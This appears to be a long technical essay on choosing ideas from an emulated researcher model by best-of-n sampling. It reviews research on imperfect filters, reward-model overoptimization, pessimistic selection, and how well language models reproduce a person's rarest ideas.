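Among the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share was wrong for weaker models than for stronger ones, which gave the weaker models a lower maximum accuracy. For several of them, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered first attempts, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o however many samples they drew. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect. The models date from 2024 or earlier and today's are far more capable, but the argument doesn't depend on which models are current.

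On HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, Iyengar confirmed the related result that wrong programs pass the tests more often when they come from a stronger model. Stronger models still have higher precision in the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, because they write fewer wrong programs. If research ideas behave similarly, emulating a better researcher will produce fewer bad proposals, but those will be harder to filter out.

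Stroebl and colleagues then tested how many attempts are worthwhile when wrong programs are penalized. The procedure drew programs until one passed the original tests or it reached a maximum number of attempts. A correct program added 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracted a fixed penalty, and the score was 0 if no program passed. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best maximum was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the attempts themselves subtracted nothing from the score. When the penalty was high enough, making no attempt was best. For some models, such as the Code Llama family, the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was small, and the researchers found no intuitive explanation for the difference.

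### Why late successes are less trustworthy

Later attempts are riskier, even though each draw is independent of those before it, because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks get a passing program within a few attempts, so the tasks that still have none are mostly hard ones, where a larger share of passing programs is wrong.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, Stroebl and colleagues count 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance that each attempt is correct, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. From these figures, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. The share rises to 42% for tasks whose first pass comes on the second attempt and 58% on the third, and it levels off near 63%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the expected value of an attempt turns negative at the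 third.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model had needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution, then asked human experts to re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models given the same task rejected only 24% and 13% of the last group. An operator who relied on models like these to audit the filter would have badly underestimated its errors.

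The same thing can happen when an operator samples an emulated researcher on several open problems. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 1% of the researcher's proposals are good on one problem in ten and none are good on the others. The operator takes ten problems, one of them promising, and draws proposals on each until the filter accepts one. The filter accepts 90% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones, so the proposal it accepts on the promising problem is good 48% of the time. On the other nine, it eventually accepts a bad proposal. The chance that at least one of the ten accepted proposals is good is therefore also 48%.

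The acceptance rate helps somewhat to tell the problems apart. In 1,000 draws, the filter would accept about 19 proposals on the promising problem and about 10 on each of the others. An operator who knew the false positive rate accurately could use this difference to decide where to look more closely. The signal is much weaker in the original running example, where the filter accepts about 11 proposals in 1,000, compared with 10 if the researcher had no good ideas. Chance variation between pools is larger than that difference.

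## When do more samples make the chosen idea worse?

A bigger pool can make the chosen idea worse on average with some kinds of error, but not in the normal model or with a simple yes-or-no filter.

Suppose a reviewer gives consistently decent marks to sound proposals, low marks to most flawed ones, and very high marks to a few flawed ones. In a pool of ten, a sound proposal usually scores highest. A pool of 10,000 probably contains several flawed proposals with very high marks, and one of them wins. Sound proposals still score higher on average, but the winner of a large pool depends on the extreme scores.

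### Good and bad proposals compete for the top score

Best-of-*n* picks a good proposal only if the highest-scoring good proposal outscores the highest-scoring bad one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this competition for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong.

Going from one sample to two helps if a random good proposal outscores a random bad one more than half the time. If a share *p* of proposals is good, two draws are both good with probability *p*² and mixed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the filter picks the good one from a mixed pair with probability *w*, the chosen proposal is good with probability *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*, which is above *p* exactly when *w* is above one half.

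At large *n*, only the upper tails of the score distributions matter. If scores are normally distributed within each group, the top score in a group is roughly its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln *n*). The second term keeps growing with *n*, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually has the top score, whatever the means. This gives four patterns for the chance that the chosen idea is good.

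| | Good proposals' scores vary more | Bad proposals' scores vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals score higher on average | Rises towards 100% | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Bad proposals score higher on average | Falls, then rises towards 100% | Falls towards 0% |

The top right pattern is the treacherous one, because an operator who tests the filter on small pools will see it working.

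To estimate where the curve turns, Yano and colleagues set the two top scores equal. If good proposals have mean score *μ*₁ and standard deviation *σ*₁, and bad ones have *μ*₂ and *σ*₂, then *μ*₁ + *σ*₁√(2 ln *n*) = *μ*₂ + *σ*₂√(2 ln *n*). Solving for *n* gives

*n*\* = exp( (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² / (2(*σ*₂ − *σ*₁)²) ).

If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the turning point *n*\* is e⁸, or about 3,000. Halving the filter's average advantage, so that the means differ by only 1, cuts *n*\* to e², or about 7.

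The formula gives only a rough scale. It ignores how rare good proposals are, and it gives the *n* at which the bad proposals' top score catches up with the good proposals' top score, which can be much larger than the best *n*. The table shows the chance that the selected proposal is good when the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations are 1 for good proposals and 1.5 for bad ones. With these values, *n*\* is about 3,000.

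| Number of draws, *n* | Half of proposals are good | One in 1,000 is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 86% | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 0.48% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 0.22% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.02% |

The best pool size is about 30 when half of the proposals are good, and about 100 when one in 1,000 is good, as in the running example. In the running example, best-of-*n* never has even a 1% chance of picking a good proposal, and the winner from a pool of a million is less likely to be good than a single random draw.

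This happens because, beyond some point, a higher score is weaker evidence that a proposal is good. If bad proposals have a mean score of 0 and good ones a mean of 2, the strongest evidence is a score of 3.6, which is about 7.4 times as common among good proposals as among bad ones. That score raises the odds that a proposal is good from 1 in 1,000 to about 7 in 1,000. Above 3.6 the ratio falls, and above about 6.3 a high score counts against a proposal.

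### How common the pattern is in practice

Yano and colleagues used 10,000 sampled answers per problem, covering 2,878 pairs of a mathematics or programming problem and a model that answered it. Six reward models scored the answers. A reward model is a language model trained, usually on people's preferences, to give each output a score.

In about 71% of the cases, right answers scored higher on average while wrong answers varied more, which is the condition for a rise and then a fall. The turning point *n*\*, calculated from average means and variances, is near 20 for one reward model on grade-school mathematics and near 25,000 for another on competition problems. Rounding in the published variance of the wrong answers alone could move the second figure anywhere between 5,000 and 200,000, because the formula squares a ratio and then exponentiates it, which greatly magnifies small errors in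 the inputs.

Average accuracy over many problems can rise with more samples even while accuracy on some of those problems falls. With the smallest of the Skywork reward models, accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% at 32 samples to 37.3% at 8,192. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as showing the decline, accuracy peaked at 16.3% with 256 samples and fell to 3.7% with 8,192.

### When the filter makes enormous errors

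Research proposals are rarely just right or wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats value as a matter of degree and models the score as true value plus error. It examines the expected true value of a proposal that scores above a threshold *t*, as *t* rises without limit. This is not exactly best-of-*n*, but a larger pool raises the winning score much as a higher *t* does.

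They prove two contrasting results, both of which assume that the error is independent of the true value.

- If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to the average of the unselected proposals. The score keeps rising, but selection ends up achieving nothing.
- If the error has a sufficiently light tail (one that shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does) and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

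An example shows why the tails matter so much. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a proposal scores 10. It could be an average proposal with an error of 10, or an excellent one with a true value of 3 and an error of 7. Average proposals are about 90 times as common as those with a true value of 3.

If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error of 7 is about 100 billion times as common as an error of 10, so the excellent proposal is by far the better explanation. If errors follow a power law with a tail exponent of 2, an error of 7 is only about three times as common, and the average proposal is about 30 times as likely as the excellent one. At a score of 100, the excellent proposal needs an error of 97 and the average proposal needs an error of 100, but an error of 97 is only 10% more common. An enormous score is then strong evidence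 of an enormous error in the filter and almost no evidence that the proposal is excellent.

The condition on the true value's tail matters for research because citation data suggest that a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. If true value has the heavier tail, most of the highest scores belong to exceptional proposals, so it is right to pick the top-scoring idea from many samples. As with right and wrong answers, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

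Rescaling the scores doesn't help. Taking logarithms makes a heavy-tailed set of scores lighter-tailed, but best-of-*n* still picks the same proposal because it uses only the order of the scores.

### When errors depend on quality

The assumption of independence is doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Assuming only that the filter is unbiased at every level of quality isn't enough. In a variant of their counterexample, the filter scores a proposal correctly if its true value is more than one standard deviation from average, and adds normal noise with standard deviation 2 to the rest. The errors average zero for every true value, and their tails are light. But very high scores come almost entirely from ordinary proposals, because noise produces such scores more often than true quality does. The expected gain stays below about one standard deviation, however hard the operator selects.

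A filter for research ideas could plausibly behave this way. Reviewers may agree about an excellent proposal they understand but disagree widely about ordinary ones that sound ambitious.

Kwa and colleagues also checked the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a language model looked approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), Starling's results were ambiguous, while the smaller model's scores looked normal. A search for strings with unusually high scores found only modest scores, on strings that the language model would almost never have written.

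This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers measured only scores and had to infer that the errors were light-tailed too. A sample of 16,000 texts also provides little information about an error that occurs once in a million. The results for both reward models may not hold for human reviewers or research proposals.

### The first measurements of overoptimization

Overoptimization means selecting so hard on a score that true value falls while the score still rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its choices. Finally,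 they selected responses with the smaller models and measured the true value of the winners with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the results fit the curve *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*). Here *R* is the gain in gold score, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the filter. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

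By this formula, the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, the gain declines slowly. If the peak came at *n* = 1,000, a pool of 60,000 would keep about 91% of the peak gain, and the gain would vanish only at around 50 billion samples. In these experiments, overshooting the best *n* somewhat would waste computation but reduce quality only slightly.

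Filters did better when they were larger or had more training data. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. When the researchers used a model five times as large to write the responses, selection improved its output less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this carries over to research ideas, a better emulated researcher would produce better ideas before selection, but selecting harder would start to make the chosen idea worse at about the same point.

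Gao and colleagues note that independent normal noise cannot explain the decline, because with such noise true value always rises with the score. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depended on quality, and that outputs that scored high by mistake also had features that lowered their gold-model score. They add that the experiment's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the ones they measured themselves.

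*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) limits how much selection can gain from a given amount of training data. In its model, the responses' true values are independent and normal with standard deviation *σ*, so a comparison gives information only about the responses in it. The paper proves that if *m* comparisons are relevant to the question at hand, no selection procedure can gain more than *σ*√(2 ln(1 + 2*m*)). This limit is 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million.

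One recommendation is to allow a KL divergence of about ln *m*, where *m* is the number of comparisons used to train the filter. For best-of-*n*, the pool should then grow roughly in proportion to *m*. With a larger pool, the choice depends on distinctions that the filter hasn't learned to make. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a formula of this kind explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The formula may be too pessimistic for a filter that can generalise from one proposal to another.

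### Why a small average error gives little protection

Developers usually report a filter's average error on typical outputs, but best-of-*n* selects for untypical ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the consequences.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and let *ε* be the filter's root-mean-square error over the base distribution. Suppose also that the filter scores every proposal correctly except for one worthless kind, which appears once in 10,000 draws and gets a 1 instead of a 0. The mean squared error is then 1/10,000, so *ε* is only 0.01. A pool of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one of these proposals, and a pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Whenever one appears, it beats every proposal that scores less than 1.

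More generally, proposals that together make up 1/*n* of the base distribution can each have an error as large as √*n* · *ε* without raising the root-mean-square error above *ε*. Best-of-*n* is likely to draw at least one of them.

A small pool, by contrast, may contain nothing good. Huang and colleagues describe this risk with a coverage coefficient *C*, which measures how much the base distribution must change to match a better target distribution. In the running example, if the target distribution always produces a good proposal, the probability of getting one has to rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1, so *C* is 1,000.

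They show that the expected shortfall of best-of-*n* relative to the target is at most a constant times

*C* ln(1/*ε*)/*n* + √*n* · *ε*.

As the pool grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The operator can adjust only *n*, which must be large enough to find good proposals but small enough to avoid misleading ones. In unfavourable cases, even the best *n* leaves a shortfall proportional to *ε*^(2/3), whereas the best possible method leaves a shortfall proportional to *ε*. For *ε* = 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

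But best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* does almost as well as any method if the target never multiplies the probability of any output by much more than *C*. This condition holds when the operator values all good proposals equally, but not when the operator wants the very best ones, whose probabilities need a much larger increase.

No selection method can fully make up for a poor filter. With *C* = 1,000 and *ε* = 0.01, some arrangement of errors makes every method fall short by at least 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale.

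### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that gives less weight to scores that could be extreme errors. Their method sets a threshold, discards proposals that score below it, and picks one of the others at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A parameter *β* controls how cautious the method is.

The method can raise a proposal's probability by at most a factor of about 1/*β*, however large the pool, whereas best-of-*n* can raise it by a factor of *n*. The method's performance therefore cannot drop below a fixed level as the pool grows.

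The best *β* is about *ε*/√*C*. For *ε* = 0.01 and *C* = 1,000, the maximum factor is about 3,200. In the earlier example, the method would return the worthless full-marks proposal at most about a third of the time, while best-of-*n* with a huge pool would return it nearly always. However, the operator has to know the filter's average error and the share of good proposals to set *β*, and neither is easy to measure in research.

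In experiments, the pessimistic method improved modestly on best-of-*n*. Huang and colleagues gave both methods up to 8,192 answers from a small language model. On mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark, with the reward model Gemma-RM, the pessimistic method improved accuracy over a single answer by 14.3%, and best-of-*n* improved it by 7.6%. With stronger reward models, the two methods often did about equally well, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method somewhat, because the researchers tuned *β* but kept *n* fixed. They suspect the gap was small because answers to these tasks are either right or wrong, and they expect a larger gap when answers are judged by richer standards, such as the quality of a proof.

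Other researchers agree that pessimism can help but disagree about when to use it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, for a model with normally distributed outputs, a correctly configured form of pessimism is strictly better than best-of-*n*. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge methods by how often the chosen output beats a rival, and they prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-*n* are suboptimal by that standard. But they also find that best-of-*n* is open to overoptimization, and they propose a variant that prevents it. For research ideas, average value seems a better standard than win rate, which counts a slight improvement and a breakthrough equally.

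*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the distribution of scores to set how cautious the selection should be. It shows that light-tailed scores favour taking the top candidate and heavy-tailed scores favour pessimism, so its method estimates the heaviness of the tail separately for each prompt. In research, scores can have a heavy tail because the filter makes huge errors or because a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-*n* can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if good answers dominate the tail. The operator can't tell from the scores alone whether the tail comes from errors or from good ideas, and the two cases need opposite responses.

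### Picking at random from the top fraction

A simpler way to soften selection is to pick at random from the top fraction *q* of the pool, as a quantilizer does. The aim here is to keep the chosen idea good, not to obtain the safety bounds that first motivated quantilizers.

If the operator instead picks at random from the top 1% of proposals by score, a larger pool no longer pushes the choice towards more extreme scores. In the normal example with one good proposal in 1,000, this pick is good about 0.68% of the time, whether the pool has 10,000 proposals or a million. Best-of-*n* does about as well at its best pool size, but its pick is good only 0.22% of the time with 10,000 proposals and 0.02% with a million.

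The operator needs to know roughly where in the ranking a higher score stops meaning a better proposal, but doesn't need a model of the filter's errors. Being too cautious lowers the expected value of the chosen proposal. With a perfect filter and normally distributed values, a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the best of 10,000 averages 3.85. If value is heavy-tailed, the loss is much greater, because most of the value lies in the few proposals at the top.

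### Stopping early

If the chance of success rises and then falls, the operator can try to stop drawing near the peak. Yano and colleagues designed a rule that does this without knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 draws, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores, treats the higher-scoring group as right answers and the other as wrong ones, and calculates *n*\*. It stops drawing if the lower group's scores vary more than the higher group's and the pool has already reached *n*\*.

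With the smallest Skywork reward model and a limit of 8,192 samples, the stopping rule used 28% fewer samples and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On the problems where accuracy declined with more samples, it raised final accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, still far below the peak of 16.3%. The assumption that right answers score higher on average failed in about 11% of cases, but stopping early could have prevented a later recovery in only 1.4% of cases.

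The rule needs a sizeable group of good answers that the scores separate from the bad ones. If only one in 1,000 of an emulated researcher's proposals is good, a pool of 1,000 would contain about one good proposal. The two fitted curves would then most likely describe two kinds of bad proposal, and the calculated stopping point would be meaningless.

The operator could instead ask experts to judge the winners from pools of different sizes and see where quality starts to fall. In the normal example with half of proposals good, the winner's chance of being good falls from 86% at *n* = 100 to 78% at *n* = 1,000, and about 360 expert judgements at each size would usually be enough to detect the difference. If one proposal in 1,000 is good, the same increase in *n* lowers the chance from 0.67% to 0.48%, and detecting that would take about 25,000 judgements at each size.

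## How well can a model reproduce a researcher's rarest ideas?

The calculations so far assumed that the emulated researcher has good ideas as often as the real one. Best-of-*n* depends on this assumption more than most uses of imitation, because nearly all its value comes from a thousandth of the base distribution or less. A model can imitate a researcher very well on average and still be badly wrong in that small part of the distribution.

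### Why training barely constrains the tail

Language models learn by minimizing log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what a person wrote. The average loss over everything the person might write is lowest when the model's probabilities match the person's, and any mismatch raises it by the KL divergence between the two distributions. Perfect training would therefore produce a model that is calibrated even for the person's rarest ideas.

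In practice, the tail has very little effect on the loss. Suppose the researcher has a good idea once in 1,000 proposals, the model has one once in 10,000, and the model is otherwise perfect. Each good idea in the training data costs the model an extra ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but only one proposal in 1,000 is good. On the other 999, the model does slightly better than a calibrated one, because it gives ordinary proposals a little more probability. The expected loss rises by

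0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014 nats per proposal.

Even a model that had good ideas only once in a billion proposals would have a loss only 0.013 nats higher. The total loss on a page of text is typically hundreds of nats, so training gains far more from getting the researcher's favourite phrases right than from matching how often the researcher has good ideas.

The same error has a much larger effect on the operator. A 95% chance of at least one good idea now takes 30,000 draws instead of 3,000, and the precision of the filter that accepts 90% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones falls from about 8% to about 1%.

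The researcher's writings also contain little evidence about the difference. On average, the evidence would favour the calibrated model over the other by 20 to 1 only after about 2,100 proposals, which is more than eight years of work at one proposal per working day.

A model that has learned how the researcher reasons could still produce the rarest ideas at the right rate. But its accuracy in the tail then depends on how well it generalizes, and bad generalization there would be almost impossible to detect from the training loss.

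### When the model adds mistakes of its own

A model can also give too much probability to ideas the researcher would rarely or never have. Suppose it draws from the researcher's exact distribution 99.9% of the time, and the other 0.1% of the time writes something the researcher never would, such as a confident proposal based on a misread result. This raises the log loss by only 0.001 nats. But if the filter gives these mistakes the highest scores, it will select one in 63% of pools of 1,000 proposals.

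If the filter catches the mistakes, they only waste samples. But a reviewer with long experience of human proposals may be poorly prepared for errors no human makes.

The total variation distance, *δ*, covers both kinds of error. It is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under two distributions. *δ* is 0.0009 in the example with too few good ideas and 0.001 in the example with added mistakes.

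This distance limits how much the results of selection can differ between the model and the person. We can pair draws from the two so that each pair matches with probability 1 − *δ*. Among *n* pairs, the chance that at least one pair differs is at most *nδ*. If no pair differs, the two pools are the same and the filter picks the same winner from both. So the probability of any outcome, such as picking a bad idea, can differ between the two pools by at most *nδ*.

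The same argument applies to a test that takes *n* samples and classifies them as the person's or the model's. Its advantage is the probability that it outputs "model" when the samples came from the model, minus the probability that it outputs "model" when they came from the person. This advantage is at most *nδ*.

For small *n*, the bound can be close to the actual gap. In the example where the model produces too few good ideas, 100 draws contain at least one good idea 9.5% of the time for the researcher and 1.0% of the time for the model. The gap is 8.5 percentage points, just under the bound of 9. At *n* = 1,000, the gap is 54 points and the bound is 90. Above about 1,100 draws, the bound exceeds 100 points and no longer limits the gap.

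To rely on this guarantee, an operator would have to know *δ*, and the log loss is a poor guide to it. Pinsker's inequality implies that the advantage is at most √(*nK*/2), where *K* is the KL divergence per proposal. To keep this bound below 10% at *n* = 1,000, *K* must be below 0.00002 nats. Nobody can measure *K* that precisely, because that would require knowing the lowest achievable loss, which depends on how unpredictable the researcher is, and that is also unknown.

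### An experiment where the true probabilities were known

Both kinds of error appeared together in a controlled experiment. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a GPT-2-medium model, which is tiny by today's standards, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the sentences it generated as the language. They then trained new models on a million of these sentences and compared the new models' probabilities for 500,000 fresh sentences with the true probabilities.

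The new models gave the fresh sentences too little probability. Some shortfall is inevitable, because the log of the ratio of the model's probability to the true probability, averaged over sentences from the language, equals minus the KL divergence, which is negative for any imperfect model. It is more informative that the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences and that more data did not remove it. When LeBrun and colleagues trained on 30 million sentences, the error shrank at first and then levelled off.

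After about five passes through the training data, GPT-2-medium had learned the probabilities of its training sentences almost exactly, including the rare ones, but it still underestimated the probabilities of sentences it had not seen. Good performance on the training data therefore did not reveal the problem.

The researchers applied up to 30 random edits to each test sentence and scored the resulting 15 million strings to find where the missing probability had gone. The model trained on 30 million sentences gave the heavily edited strings too much probability. It had moved probability from rare but well-formed sentences to malformed ones.

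The models were small, and the artificial language probably had less structure than a real one, though LeBrun and colleagues think this made their models' task easier. The results are also about rare sentences, whereas an operator cares about rare ideas, which a researcher can express in ordinary sentences. Still, the experiment shows that a model can produce rare genuine sentences too seldom and rare wrong ones too often, which is the worst combination for best-of-*n*.

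### Why nobody can check the tail directly

As with good ideas, it takes about 3*N* samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in *N*. So to show with 95% confidence that a certain kind of mistake is rarer than 1 in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 samples without one. A model can write these quickly, but someone still has to read them.

The measurement is limited by how many proposals the researcher can write. At one per working day, 3,000 proposals take 12 years. Measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about a third requires around ten good ideas, or 10,000 proposals, which would take 40 years. The operator also needs the rate for a particular problem, and the researcher has left no proposals on problems they never faced, which are the ones for which an operator would most want an emulation.

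One partial test is to train a model on a researcher's work up to some date and see how often it produces an idea the researcher had later. The operator must exclude the later work, and anything based on it, from the training data. If the model produces the idea once in 10,000 draws, that rate might be accurate, because the researcher may have been lucky to think of it. A single case can't show whether the rate is accurate, but tests on many researchers could show which training methods give the most probability to later ideas.

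Extrapolation can reduce the number of samples needed from the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would give dangerous information in response to any of a very large number of queries, using a much smaller test set. For each query, they estimated the probability *p* of the unwanted behaviour, even when the behaviour was far too rare to expect in a single response, and converted *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

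For example, suppose the most susceptible query has a *p* of 1 in 1,000,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the logarithm of *p* by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the highest *p* will be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a broader range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a similar extrapolation with a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query.

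The error in the running example is a factor of ten, the difference between one good idea in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so even a successful forecast could miss it. Jones and colleagues also warn that the result depends on which queries are in the test set, and that a small set may not reach the part of the tail that matters. Most importantly, the method describes only the model's tail, and checking calibration requires comparing that tail with the person's.

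The forum post *When can a mimic surprise you?* suggests a way to make that comparison for features that people can label. It mainly claims that someone who can forecast a model's training data can also forecast the model's output, at least in broad terms, if the model imitates that data well. For example, a colleague who knows that a tenth of a researcher's proposals involve building a new instrument should find about the same share among the imitations.

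The post proposes training one classifier on real texts and another on imitations, and testing both on imitations. The gap in their performance should shrink as the imitator improves. But the post notes that different features could converge at very different rates. A match on common features is therefore weak evidence of a match on rare ones.

### When the imitator cannot copy the successes

All this assumes the model could in principle match the researcher. Christiano's main objection to the copycat, in *Against mimicry*, is about a machine that can't match the person it imitates.

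In his example, a robot is learning to imitate a person who stacks blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over after adding the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only by taking ten seconds, whereas it can fail almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because its failures look like the person's, but the person never takes ten seconds to succeed. The trainer, however, wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, even though the person never does.

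The total variation distance from the person is 0.95 for the robot that always fails and 1 for the robot that always succeeds slowly. Training that minimizes this distance would therefore favor the robot that always fails.

The objection is weaker for research ideas in one respect. A finished proposal doesn't show how long it took to write or how its author arrived at the idea. A model that has to work through hundreds of cases the researcher would have skipped can still write a matching proposal, so training on finished proposals doesn't penalize the model for taking longer. Training on notebooks does, because they record the researcher's steps, but they are also the best record of how often the researcher has each kind of idea.

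The type of training matters too. The robot can stop trying to stack, but a language model trained with log loss can't rule out good ideas in the same way, because the loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the person writes. It has to spread some probability over texts that resemble good ideas in the ways it can reproduce. If it can copy the style of an insight but not the substance, much of that probability will go to proposals that only sound insightful.

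In another respect, the problem is worse for ideas. The trainer would notice within a few trials that a robot always fails, but in the running example, a model that replaced every good idea with an ordinary one would be at a distance of only 0.001 from the researcher.

Christiano gives a second example in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital. A person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the machine cannot learn to do. An evaluator trained to distinguish the person from the machine may learn that only the person collects stars. The machine then spends its time trying to collect them and scores badly, even if it could have matched the person's score by other means.

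His remedy is for the person to meet the machine halfway. In this case, the person stops collecting stars and the evaluator starts again. A researcher could similarly avoid ideas that depend on experience the model lacks, such as working with an unreliable instrument. This would make the imitation more accurate, but the researcher might have to leave out some of their best ideas.

Christiano also suggests falling back on maximization, for example by training the machine to maximize a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. Slow stacking would then score well. But the training would again search for whatever the rater rewards, and an operator who chose imitation was hoping to avoid that search.

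### Evidence from models of real people

The closest attempt to emulate a particular thinker is probably a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, an early language model, on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and kept the model's first four usable answers to each without picking the best. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

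Twenty-five experts on his work picked the right answer 51% of the time, where guessing would have given 20%. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize the right answer, they recognized it about 39% of the time. This is impressive for such an early model. But the study had only 40 machine answers, and a kind of mistake that appeared in none of them could still occur in about 7% of the model's answers. We can therefore learn about typical answers from this result, but almost nothing about answers that appear once in 1,000.

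Larger studies have examined "digital twins", which are language models prompted with detailed information about a real person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes.

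The twins' answers were 75% accurate, where 100% means perfect agreement. A model with no information about the person reached 73%, and random answers reached 63%, so the average accuracy was weak evidence that the model had captured the individual. Within each outcome, the correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) also found, in a separate survey about trust in health care, that the twins' answers clustered near the middle of the scale.

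Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed the results of Peng and colleagues together with three other datasets. For the median question, the standard deviation of the models' answers was between 49% and 63% of that of the human answers in three datasets, and 99% in the fourth, a survey about politics.

Narrowing on this scale would make the model far less likely to produce ideas as good as the researcher's best. Suppose the quality of a researcher's ideas follows a bell curve, and the model has the right average but only 63% of the spread. The cutoff for the top thousandth of the researcher's ideas is 3.09 of the researcher's standard deviations above average, which is 4.9 of the model's. The model would produce an idea that good about once in two million draws.

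These results may not apply to best-of-*n*, which depends on how much repeated draws from one emulated person vary. The studies measured the spread across many twins, each of which usually answered a question once. Twins could differ too little from one another while each varied too much from draw to draw, or the reverse. None of the studies measured the spread within one person in the way an operator would need.

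Ahn and colleagues' analysis of what the models missed about each person is more directly relevant. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from each person's answer, and the models' predictions explained between 2% and 11% of the variance in the resulting deviations. In all four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

Most of what the model missed was not noise. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in deviations was stable. Most of this stable variance came from how each person responded to specific questions, rather than from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas the person's own earlier answers recovered 58%. The nearest equivalent in research is how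 one scientist's view of a specific problem differs from most others' views. If the results carry over, a prompted emulation would mostly give an average researcher's answer to the problem, with a slight tilt towards the individual's.

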